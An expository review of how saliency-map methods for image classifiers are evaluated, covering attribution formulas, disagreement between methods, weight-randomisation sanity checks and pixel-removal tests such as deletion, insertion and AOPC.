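# Evaluating saliency methods: why the tests disagree, how results depend on data and model, and what a common standard would need

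## What is a saliency map, and why is it hard to check?

A saliency map is an array of scores, one per input feature, meant to show how much each feature mattered to one output of a machine-learning model. The model is most often an image classifier, a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a number for each class on its list, such as "dog" or "fireboat". Software usually displays the map as a heatmap over the picture, bright where the scores are high. A procedure that produces such maps is called a saliency method or, in many papers, a feature attribution method.

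Developers use saliency maps to find out why a network makes mistakes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) also describes a doctor who wants to see which part of a scan led an imaging network to its diagnosis, and an engineer who extracts rules from a network to use in a simpler system. All of these people act on what the map shows, so a wrong map can do more harm than having no map.

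*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) defines a saliency method as a function of a model, an image and a class. A map for "dog" therefore differs from a map for "cat" on the same photograph. A saliency map also describes the model, not the data. A network may base its label on a small subset of the informative pixels or, if it has overfitted, on pixels that carry no real information. A correct map would show the pixels the network used, however odd they look.

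### How the methods compute their scores

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) collects the formulas of the main methods in one notation, where $f(x)$ is the network's score for the class in question, $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$, and $x'$ is a reference image that stands for the absence of content.

The simplest method takes the gradient,

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

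or its absolute value. This is the rate at which the class score would change if pixel $i$ became very slightly brighter while every other pixel stayed as it was. A computer obtains it for all pixels in one backward pass through the network, the operation that training also relies on. SmoothGrad, a common variant, averages the gradients of many copies of the image with random noise added. Either way the result describes the immediate neighbourhood of the image and nothing further off.

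Gradient times input multiplies that rate by the pixel's value:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Multiplying the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's value estimates how much that pixel contributes to the output. For a linear model without a constant term, these contributions are exact and add up to the output. For a deep network they generally do not, because the gradient can change as the pixel values go from those in the image down to zero.

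Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to deal with this. One starts from the reference image, often an all-black one, blends it step by step into the real picture, takes the gradient at each step, and averages:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The scores then add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough. The input $x'$, called the baseline, sets the replacement value, which is the value a pixel takes when it counts as absent.

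Three related methods come up often in the evaluation literature. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which takes the difference between the network's outputs for the image and for a reference image, then passes it back through the network layer by layer until all of it is assigned to pixels. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT scores over many reference images, and *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes the result as an approximation to Shapley values, which SHAP is based on. Guided backpropagation computes gradients but discards every negative signal at the network's rectified linear units (units that output zero for negative inputs).

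Grad-CAM has a coarser grain. A convolutional network slides small learned filters over the picture and produces a stack of feature maps $A^k$, each a low-resolution grid of the places where some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the last such stack, weights each feature map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds them up, and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L_{(i,j)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{(i,j)}\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{(i,j)}},$$

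where $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid and ReLU is the step that replaces negative numbers by zero. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph. The scores do not divide the output among pixels, and they do not add up to anything in particular.

Removal-based methods need no gradients. They remove parts of the image, rerun the network and record how its output changes. Occlusion covers one patch $p$ at a time, for instance with a grey square, and scores the patch by the drop in output, $f(x) - f(x \text{ without } p)$. LIME makes many copies of the image with random segments blanked out, then fits a small linear model that predicts the network's output from which segments remain. Copies closer to the original carry more weight in the fit, and the fitted coefficients are the segments' scores.

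SHAP borrows the Shapley value, a rule from 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Here the features are the players. One adds them to an empty input in every possible order, and the score of feature $i$ is the average change in output at the moment it enters:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

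In this formula, $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, $S$ is a set of features already present, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only those are present. There are $2^d$ such sets, too many to evaluate when each pixel is a feature, so practitioners group pixels into segments and evaluate only a sample of the sets. KernelSHAP fits a regression much like LIME's to the sampled sets, with weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values when the regression covers every set.

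### One small function and two tests

A model's output is saturated when it has reached its maximum and small changes in the input no longer affect it. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrated this with a small network that behaves like $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$. Its output rises with the sum of the two features until it reaches 1, then stays there. The features could be a muzzle and a tail in a dog detector, where either is enough for full confidence. At the input $(1, 1)$, both are present, and a small change to either leaves the output at 1.

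At $(1,1)$ the sum is 2, which is above the ceiling, so the gradient and gradient times input are both $(0, 0)$. Integrated gradients from $(0,0)$ follows the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the sum is $2\alpha$. The slope in each direction is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the average is 0.5 and the scores are $(0.5, 0.5)$.

We can remove a feature by setting it to 0. Removing $x_1$ leaves the output at $\min(1, 0 + 1) = 1$, and so does removing $x_2$. Removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0.

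Suppose a researcher tests the maps by removing one feature at a time and comparing its score with the change in output. The output doesn't change, so the gradient's score of 0 matches exactly, while integrated gradients is off by 0.5 for each feature. Suppose another researcher requires the scores to add up to the total change between the empty input and the full one, which is 1. Integrated gradients passes because its scores are 0.5 and 0.5, but the gradient fails because its scores add up to 0. The other methods agree with either the gradient or integrated gradients.

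| Method | Scores at (1, 1) | Error when one feature goes | Error on the total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient; gradient times input | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Guided backpropagation | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Exact Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT (its basic "Rescale" rule) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |

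LIME has no fixed place in the table because its scores for the two features depend on a weighting that the user chooses, often by keeping the software's default. If all four combinations of present and absent features carry equal weight, the fitted coefficients are 0.5 each. They fall toward 0 as the fully blanked input is given less weight.

Which scores are right depends on the question. Zero is right if someone wants to know whether the detector would still report a dog with the muzzle covered, and 0.5 each is right if they want to divide the credit for the final score. Shrikumar and colleagues regard the zeros as a failure because both features plainly carry information that the model uses.

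The conflict also depends on the input. At $(0.3, 0.3)$ the model is below its ceiling, so the function behaves like a plain sum, and gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion all give 0.3 per feature. At $(0.8, 0.8)$, removing one feature lowers the output by 0.2, but the gradient is 0 and integrated gradients gives 0.5. Occlusion matches the 0.2 by construction, because it is the same calculation as the single-removal test. Integrated gradients also passes the adding-up test by construction, because of the completeness formula. Researchers learn very little about a method from a test it passes by construction.

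In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proposed Sensitivity-n, a metric with an explicit setting for the number of features to remove. In this example, removing two features instead of one reverses the ranking. Real images have tens of thousands of pixels, with much redundancy among them, so there is little reason to expect the number removed to matter less.

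### Disagreement on the same prediction

Users of saliency methods run into these differences in practice. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always apply several methods to one prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the results disagree. To them, disagreement meant that two methods picked different top features, ranked them in a different order, or gave the same feature opposite signs. They did not count differences in the raw numbers, because 24 of the 25 thought those could not be compared.

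Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures of agreement and used them to compare six methods on two tabular datasets, a news text dataset, and an image dataset. For the images, they used ResNet-18, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs, and 1,449 pictures from another collection, PASCAL VOC 2012. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole segments, and their rankings correlated at 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their rankings correlated at 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the scored units may explain the difference. But LIME and KernelSHAP are also similar methods, since both fit regressions to copies of the image with parts blanked out, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the units from the effect of the methods.

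On COMPAS, a tabular dataset with seven facts about each of several thousand criminal defendants, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. Each method disagreed strongly with both methods in the other pair, on every measure and every model on which all four ran.

*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a geoscience paper, makes a distinction that fits this split. Sensitivity is how fast the output changes with a feature, and attribution is how much of the output the feature supplies. Sensitivity is measured in output per unit of input, and attribution in units of output. The paper's example is $\sin(X_1) + \cos(X_2)$ at the point $(0,0)$. The slope is 1 in the direction of $X_1$ and 0 in the direction of $X_2$, so by sensitivity only $X_1$ matters. But the sine term is 0 there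 and the cosine term is 1, so by attribution $X_2$ supplies the whole output. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, while gradient times input and integrated gradients measure attribution. The split was less clean on the news text, where all four gradient methods correlated fairly well, so the distinction probably explains only some of the disagreement.

Sarpong and Commey base a general reply on this kind of observation. Saliency methods differ in what they compare the image with, how they represent an absent feature, and which altered inputs they feed to the model. Two methods that differ on these points compute different quantities, so we should expect their results to differ. Their disagreement is therefore not evidence that either method is at fault, and it reveals little about the model.

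The same thing can happen within a single method. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at $(1,1)$, integrated gradients gives $(0.5, 0.5)$ from the reference point $(0,0)$ and $(0, 1)$ from the reference point $(1, 0)$. According to *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), occlusion heatmaps also highlight different regions when the size of the grey square changes.

Sarpong and Commey propose that anyone who finds a disagreement between two methods should first confirm that both explain the same output over the same units, then compare their reference images and how they treat absent features, and then estimate how much of the difference is sampling error. A difference should count as substantive only if it remains after these checks.

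The reply is right, and an example from Sundararajan and colleagues supports it. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with the reference point $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$, the smaller value and the one that sets the minimum, while Shapley values split it evenly. Both sets of attributions sum to the change in output from the reference point, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference between them is somewhat subjective. However, the reply rests on definitions and does not show that any particular method is sound, since a procedure with a bug will also disagree with the others. It also does not help a user choose a method.

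Some researchers would still call such differences the problem itself. *GRANITE* (2026) defines disagreement as the part of the difference between two explanations that comes from how they mask features and treat interactions, and its method looks for regions of the data where that part is small. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) goes further and adds agreement between explanation methods to the model's training objective. This may spare users some confusion, but if a model was trained to make explanations agree, their agreement is weak evidence that either map is correct.

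### What a check would have to establish

For a trained network on an ordinary photograph, nobody has the correct map to compare with. Gevaert and colleagues give this lack of ground truth as the reason it is so hard to tell which method works best. If a map highlights something absurd, the method may be wrong, or the network may really have relied on the absurd thing. If the researcher tests the map by altering the image, the network may also react to the alteration because it never saw such a picture in training. Sundararajan and colleagues report that every empirical test they could think of mixed up these three causes. They therefore turned to axioms, such as the requirement that two networks which compute the same function receive the same map. Axioms rule out some methods, but more than one method can satisfy them, as the $\min(x_1, x_2)$ case shows.

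Faithfulness is how accurately a saliency map reflects what the model does on a given input, while plausibility is how convincing the map looks to a person. A map can have either one without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues show a picture of a cabbage butterfly for which integrated gradients puts some of the score on the leaf beneath the insect. A viewer might find that map less plausible, but these butterflies sit on leaves and the network could well have learned the association, in which case the leaf belongs in the map. Conversely, a map that covers only the butterfly would look convincing but be unfaithful if the network made its decision from the leaf alone.

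People who have no measure of faithfulness tend to judge explanations by plausibility instead. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 participants, about half from universities and half from industry, and asked which one they would rely on. In about a third of the answers, participants chose an explanation because it matched their intuition better. In another third, they gave a reason about the method in general, such as its theory or how recently its paper had appeared. When asked how they resolve such disagreements in their daily work, 12 of 14 practitioners (86%) described personal rules of thumb or said they didn't know, and the other two said they would use a metric of faithfulness. That sample is too small to give a reliable estimate for the profession.

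Whether to trust such a metric, meaning a formula that scores a map or a method, depends on its reliability and validity. A metric is reliable if it gives consistent results, for instance if it ranks the methods in the same order on one batch of images as on the next, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. One example is the share of a map's total score that lies inside a box drawn around the butterfly. Repeating the calculation gives the same number, and the metric may well rank the methods consistently across a thousand photographs, but it is not a valid measure of faithfulness for a network that relies on leaves. A metric that measures the right quantity but ranks the methods differently from image to image is not much use either, because a user cannot use it to pick a method. The single-removal test on the min function is also perfectly repeatable, but its validity depends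 entirely on whether the user wanted to know about single removals.

In place of the missing correct map, researchers have used several kinds of evidence:

- changing the model, to see whether the map changes with it;
- removing pixels that the map ranks high or low, to see how the output responds;
- cases with a known answer, in which the experimenter has arranged what the model relies on;
- human annotations, such as boxes and outlines that people have drawn around objects;
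- tasks for users, in which people work with the maps and the researcher measures how well they do.

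## What does it show when a map does not change with the model?

A saliency map describes the model, not the data, so a network that has learned something else, or nothing, should normally produce a different map for the same picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this expectation, neither of which requires knowing the correct map. In the parameter randomisation test, the researcher replaces the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with random ones. In the label randomisation test, the researcher trains a second network on shuffled labels. In both tests, the researcher recomputes the map and measures how similar it is to the original.

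### Random weights and shuffled labels

The main version of the parameter test, cascading randomisation, starts at the top layer, the one nearest the output. The researcher replaces that layer's weights with random numbers and computes a new map for the same image, then does the same for each layer below in turn until no trained weights remain. Adebayo and colleagues also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the rest as trained, and got much the same results.

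Their main network was Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and they randomised it in 17 blocks. For MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes), both collections of small greyscale images, they used a small convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron, which has only fully connected layers.

They compared maps with four measures. The first two are Spearman rank correlations, which compare the order of the pixels when ranked by score in each map, one using signed scores and the other absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares means, variances and covariances patch by patch. The fourth is the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which summarise the direction of the edges in each part of an image. To find out what unrelated maps would score, they compared the maps of 50 ImageNet pictures with random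 noise, and every measure was very close to 0.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed with the weights. Guided backpropagation failed on every network and dataset tested, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. Their maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. Adebayo and colleagues also show an X-ray from a contest to estimate children's ages from bone images. Guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps for a trained Inception v4 network and one with completely random weights.

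Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible in their maps after several blocks of Inception v3 had random weights, and the absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG reflected this. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the label test by shuffling the training labels of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and training each network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. A network can do this only by memorising, and it does no better than chance on new images. The maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM differed substantially from those of a properly trained network. Guided backpropagation maps also changed, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, many scores changed sign while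 the digit's shape remained. An analyst could easily mistake such a map for a sensible explanation, although the network can't classify new digits reliably.

A network with random weights can still produce a sensible saliency map, partly because some methods multiply by the input. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers, pixel by pixel, the image's structure still dominated the result. Convolution also plays a part. In a network with one small filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the units around it are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and differs at an edge, so even a random filter produces a map of edges. An edge detector, which uses no model, produces pictures strikingly similar to those of guided backpropagation.

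### Why failing says more than passing

If a method returns the same map whatever the weights are, the map depends only on the image and perhaps the architecture, the design of the network. It cannot show what this network learned, since an untrained copy would have given the same map. Adebayo and colleagues allow that it might still convey something about the architecture.

Passing a randomisation check is much weaker evidence than failing one. A procedure could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator and display the resulting noise. Changing one weight would change the whole map. All four measures would come out near 0, as the comparison with noise shows, and the procedure would beat every real method while explaining nothing. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the checks necessary but not sufficient. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity after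 randomisation and takes it to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", but a pass can't support that conclusion.

An unchanged map counts against a method only if the correct map would have changed. If the trained and random networks happen to rely on the same pixels in an image, a perfect method will return similar maps and appear to fail. A method may also appear to fail because of how the researcher compared the maps.

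### Signs and black pixels

The dispute over comparison began before the full paper came out. In a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues claimed that random and trained networks produce visually and numerically similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the three inventors of integrated gradients, replied in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods* (2018), where they attributed this result to two choices in the analysis.

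One choice was to include pixels whose score could never be anything but zero. Because integrated gradients multiplies by the difference from the reference image, a black reference gives every black pixel a score of 0 in any network, and nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. These pixels form one large tied block at the bottom of both rankings (once the signs are gone), and the two rankings agree perfectly about which pixels belong to it. If a share $p$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other scores are unrelated, the rank correlation is approximately

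$$\rho = \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}.$$

For $p = 0.5$ this gives 0.86, in line with the value above 0.8 that Sundararajan and Taly found by simulation. For $p = 0.8$ it gives 0.98. So two networks with nothing in common would have produced the nearly perfect correlation in the workshop paper.

Sundararajan and Taly repeated the test on 50 MNIST images and counted only the pixels that weren't black. The correlation dropped sharply once the output layer was random, then levelled off at about 0.4. This remaining correlation is also an artefact, because the maps from before and after randomization both include the pixel's brightness as a factor. When they multiplied the images by random vectors, the absolute values of the products correlated at 0.424 on average.

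The other choice was to discard the signs, which makes pixels that count for a class look the same as pixels that count against it. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to 0 even with the black pixels included.

Sundararajan and Taly tested only integrated gradients, on one dataset, and don't claim to have shown that the method is trustworthy. They agree that the display needs more work, because people look at pictures rather than correlations. The full paper in turn reports that the signed correlation falls to zero. The remaining criticism is narrower than the original one. The scores of integrated gradients do depend on the weights, but a heatmap of their absolute values can hide this.

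### When the untrained network deserves a similar map

Guided backpropagation's maps stayed the same even when the signs were kept. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, suggest that the choice of task may be responsible. An MNIST picture contains only a digit. A random network that forms any decent representation of the picture will respond to the digit, which is also what a trained network should use, so the two maps can agree even if the method has no fault. ImageNet photographs are often similar, with one centred object that determines the label.

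In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder: it determines both which images the researcher looks at and what the trained network has learned. The standard remedy is to compare the maps within each task and average over tasks. For an image $x$, let $S(x; M_t)$ be the map for a network trained on task $t$, and $S(x; M')$ the map for an untrained one. The effect of training on the map is then

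$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x),$$

where the probability says how likely each task is, given that image. Adebayo and colleagues had in effect considered only the natural task.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to use parts of the image that an untrained one would not. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. The trained network's guided backpropagation map of an intact digit differed clearly from a random network's map. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. Both networks reached 99% accuracy, and their gradient and guided backpropagation maps highlighted the object that mattered for each task.

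They also paired small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso beside a baboon, and took the label from a fixed group of classes that included espresso. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. Guided backpropagation gave positive scores only to the espresso when applied to this network, but to both pictures when applied to an untrained one.

These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model. But the evidence consists of example maps compared by eye, for two methods, and the revised criterion is easy to satisfy because a map that changes on a single task can make the sum non-zero. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map independent of the model is no use for debugging, but conclude that the test, when done carefully, may be too weak to separate existing methods. The original finding about ordinary digits also stands, so someone with an ordinary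 digit classifier still can't tell from a guided backpropagation map whether the network has learned anything.

But if the correct map for those digits need not change, why did the plain gradient's map change?

### Noise and half-random networks

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) argues that noisy maps do well on this test, and that the gradient is noisy. Guided backpropagation did badly under randomisation, and so did layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each unit. Yet both clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients when the researchers covered high-scoring regions of the image and measured how the output changed. Several of the researchers had helped to invent LRP, so they had a stake in the answer, but their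 argument can be checked.

SSIM multiplies two terms for each pair of patches $A$ and $B$ from the same place in two maps. The first term compares their means, and the second is

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B) + c}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + c},$$

where $c$ is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated noise, their covariance is 0 and this term is close to 0. The whole product is then close to 0 too, which on this test counts as an excellent result. In deep networks with rectified linear units, the gradient varies so erratically that its statistics resemble noise. A low SSIM can therefore mean that the map followed the weights or that it was noisy from the start, and the score doesn't separate the two. Binder and colleagues extend the point to several other similarity measures.

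Their other objection is that when a researcher randomises from the top down, the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't respond to it either, so a faithful map must leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised everything above layer 12 of VGG-16, another convolutional network, LRP still showed lakes and grass as irrelevant, and outlines of fish and faces kept their scores.

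Strong signals also tend to stay strong when the weights are random. If a unit has two equally large groups of inputs, and activations in one group are at least ten times those in the other, then by their formula random weights give the weaker group the larger total contribution only about 3% of the time.

In some architectures, randomising a layer hardly alters the output. ResNets, for example, have skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer unchanged. After Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of a ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes still correlated significantly with the originals. The map barely changed, which was the right result because the network's behaviour had barely changed either.

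Binder and colleagues accept that randomizing the weights should affect the map, but they object to ranking methods by the size of the effect. They would keep the test as a yes-or-no check for any effect. They also admit that covering parts of an image produces unnatural inputs and is an imperfect criterion too. Their argument about intact lower layers applies only while some layers are intact, so it can't explain the bone X-ray case, where all the weights were random.

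### Two repairs

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) tried to repair the test. It first checked the order of randomisation on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to chance after the first layer was randomised, whether that was the top or the bottom layer. The maps changed faster when randomisation started at the bottom, including those of guided backpropagation and of an LRP variant that had seemed almost unaffected when it started at the top. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly. Both orders end with the same fully random network, so the order can affect only the maps produced before that point.

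Their smooth version of the test reduces noise in the maps by averaging. The researcher adds random noise to the image 50 times, averages the resulting maps separately for the trained and randomised networks, and compares the two averages. Gradient-based methods did worse under this version, as Binder and colleagues would predict, while guided backpropagation's score hardly changed. The widest gap in SSIM between any two methods narrowed only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Either noise explains only a little of the original spread, or averaging over 50 copies removes only part of the noise.

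The efficient version drops the comparison between maps. It rests on the idea that a random network should produce a more disordered map than a trained one. The researcher sorts the scores of a map $e$ into 100 bins and computes the entropy of the histogram, $\xi(e) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of scores in bin $i$. The result of the test is the relative rise in entropy after full randomisation,

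$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

where $\hat e$ is the map for the random network. Noise seeded by the weights no longer wins, because it is about as disordered before as after and scores near 0. But a histogram records how often each score occurs and not where. If a map moved all its high scores from a dog's muzzle to its tail, it would also score 0, exactly like a map that had not changed at all.

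Hedström and colleagues applied this version to ten methods, with VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and a small network on each of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. No method was consistently best, and guided backpropagation now ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad. They included random scores, which ignore the model, as a control. These ranked lower than under the original test, but in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad came out slightly below them. This makes the metric hard to use for ranking methods.

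They accept the original principle and list drawbacks of their repairs. The smooth version takes more computation and may misrepresent a method that is noisy in actual use, and the efficient version depends on the number of bins. The maps from every method they tested changed to some degree, so all the methods pass the yes-or-no check. The list of failures from 2018 has therefore not held up as a general verdict on methods, although the finding that guided backpropagation is insensitive on particular networks and images has held up.

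### How researchers use the test now

The test remains common, and its old problems recur. *FedXCrop* (2026) applies cascading randomisation to a network that recognises crop diseases, using 40 images of apple leaves. SmoothGrad maps still correlated with the originals at 0.75 after the classifier layer was randomised and at 0.81 after the last feature block was too. The correlation fell to 0.32 when the next few blocks were randomised, and it was 0.26 for the fully random network. *FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails and that low-level image structure, independent of what the classifier learned, determines much of its map. But image structure was the same throughout, so it can't explain the drop. More likely, the map reflected trained weights in the middle of the network, which the first two steps had not changed.

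The choice of similarity measure can still reverse a result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a map that a transformer produces as part of its own computation. After full randomisation, the map would clearly fail the test by cosine similarity, which was 0.963 between the old and new maps, but not by two other measures. The rank correlation between patches had turned negative, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps without negative values have a high cosine similarity almost regardless of where their peaks lie. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), LIME and KernelSHAP maps from two fully randomised networks similarly have a high HOG correlation, about 0.86, but a low rank correlation. Both methods score segments that software cuts from the image beforehand, so the segment outlines reappear whatever the network does.

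Even researchers who know the criticisms still use the test for ranking. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites Binder and colleagues and calls the test a complementary diagnostic, but it treats lower similarity as a sign of stronger dependence on the weights and names a best configuration on that basis.

Some recent designs address the objections. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather models with integrated gradients, randomises the weights with five different seeds and compares the maps with the input as well as with each other. This shows how much of the resemblance between two maps comes from the image-like data they share. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) studies networks that plan delivery routes and compares how much the highlighted stops affect the decision, instead of comparing the maps. Disturbing the highest-scoring stop changed the decision about 1.7 times as often in a trained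 attention-based network as in a random one, while for the other networks the ratio was about 3.5 or more. Some of what the map highlights in the attention-based network therefore comes from its architecture, which a test on the trained network alone would not have shown.

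## What does removing pixels measure?

A removal test changes the image rather than the network. It takes away the pixels that a saliency map ranks highest, reruns the network and records the output. If the network relied on those pixels, its score for the class should fall quickly. The test needs no correct map or human annotation.

A network needs a value for every pixel, however, so researchers can't actually remove one. Instead they overwrite it with something such as black, the dataset mean, noise or a blur, and much of the dispute over these tests is about which replacement to use.

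### Deletion, insertion and AOPC

In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek, Binder and colleagues treated a heatmap as a ranking of image regions. They overwrote the regions in that order and measured how fast the class score fell. On three large photograph collections, LRP did better than the gradient and deconvolution, a forerunner of guided backpropagation. All five researchers had also helped to introduce LRP that year.

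Their measure is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). Let $x^{(k)}$ be the image after $k$ removal steps and $L$ the number of steps. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

$$\mathrm{AOPC}_L = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\mathbb{E}\big[f(x) - f(x^{(k)})\big],$$

where the expectation averages over replacement values if the researcher draws them at random. A higher AOPC is better, because it means that the score fell early.

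Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed the two scores that have since become the most popular. They wanted a test that didn't depend on human opinion about where to look, since a network may recognise cars partly by the road. Their deletion score is the average class probability as the top-ranked pixels disappear. Their insertion score is the average as those pixels appear, in the same order, on a blank or blurred canvas:

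$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(x^{(k)}), \qquad \mathrm{Ins} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(\tilde x^{(k)}).$$

Here $N$ is the number of pixels and $\tilde x^{(k)}$ is a canvas that contains only the $k$ top-ranked pixels of the photograph. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

Deletion and AOPC give the same information about a map if both use the same $L$ steps and replacement values. In that case, $\mathrm{AOPC}_L = \frac{L}{L+1}\,(f(x) - \mathrm{Del})$, so the map with the lower deletion score always has the higher AOPC on a given image.

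All of these formulas remove or insert the most relevant pixels first. A researcher can also delete the least relevant pixels first, and a good map then keeps the output high for as long as possible. Inserting the top $k$ pixels produces the same picture as deleting all the others. Gevaert and colleagues point out that inserting the most relevant pixels first is therefore the same test as deleting the least relevant first, if both cover the whole image and use the same replacement values.

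Insertion rewards a map for quickly finding one sufficient set of pixels, while deletion rewards it for finding every sufficient set. In the dog detector $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, a muzzle or a tail is enough for full confidence, and an added patch of background has no effect. A map that ranks the muzzle first, the background second and the tail third gets a perfect insertion score of 1, because the muzzle alone brings the output to its maximum. Deleting in that order leaves the output at 1 until the tail is removed, so the deletion score is 2/3. A map with the order muzzle, tail, background has the same insertion score but a better deletion score of 1/3.

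*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that, in tests with a small convolutional network on 1,000 ImageNet images, sharper maps did better on deletion and more spread-out maps did better on insertion. Both scores depend only on the order of the values in a map, not their size, so multiplying the highest value by a thousand would change neither score.

### Deletion and insertion in 2026

Researchers still rely on these tests for newer architectures. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) trained a network to produce maps that score well on deletion and insertion. They explained two vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process them as a sequence. On 50,000 ImageNet images and the transformer with 16-pixel patches, their maps beat the best competitor on deletion (0.138 to 0.142, where lower is better) but trailed it on insertion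 (0.611 to 0.638). After three extra tuning steps on each test image, their method led on both.

A method trained on a metric should do well on it, so this result is weak evidence that the maps are faithful. Schinagl and colleagues call the two scores proxies and also report other tests. During training they removed whole squares of a grid, because a map optimised pixel by pixel could exploit fine artefacts that disrupt this particular architecture. The scores themselves have a similar weakness, since a map can earn a low deletion score by finding pixels whose replacement disrupts the network, whether or not those pixels carried any evidence. A variant called IROF makes this harder by removing whole segments instead of pixels.

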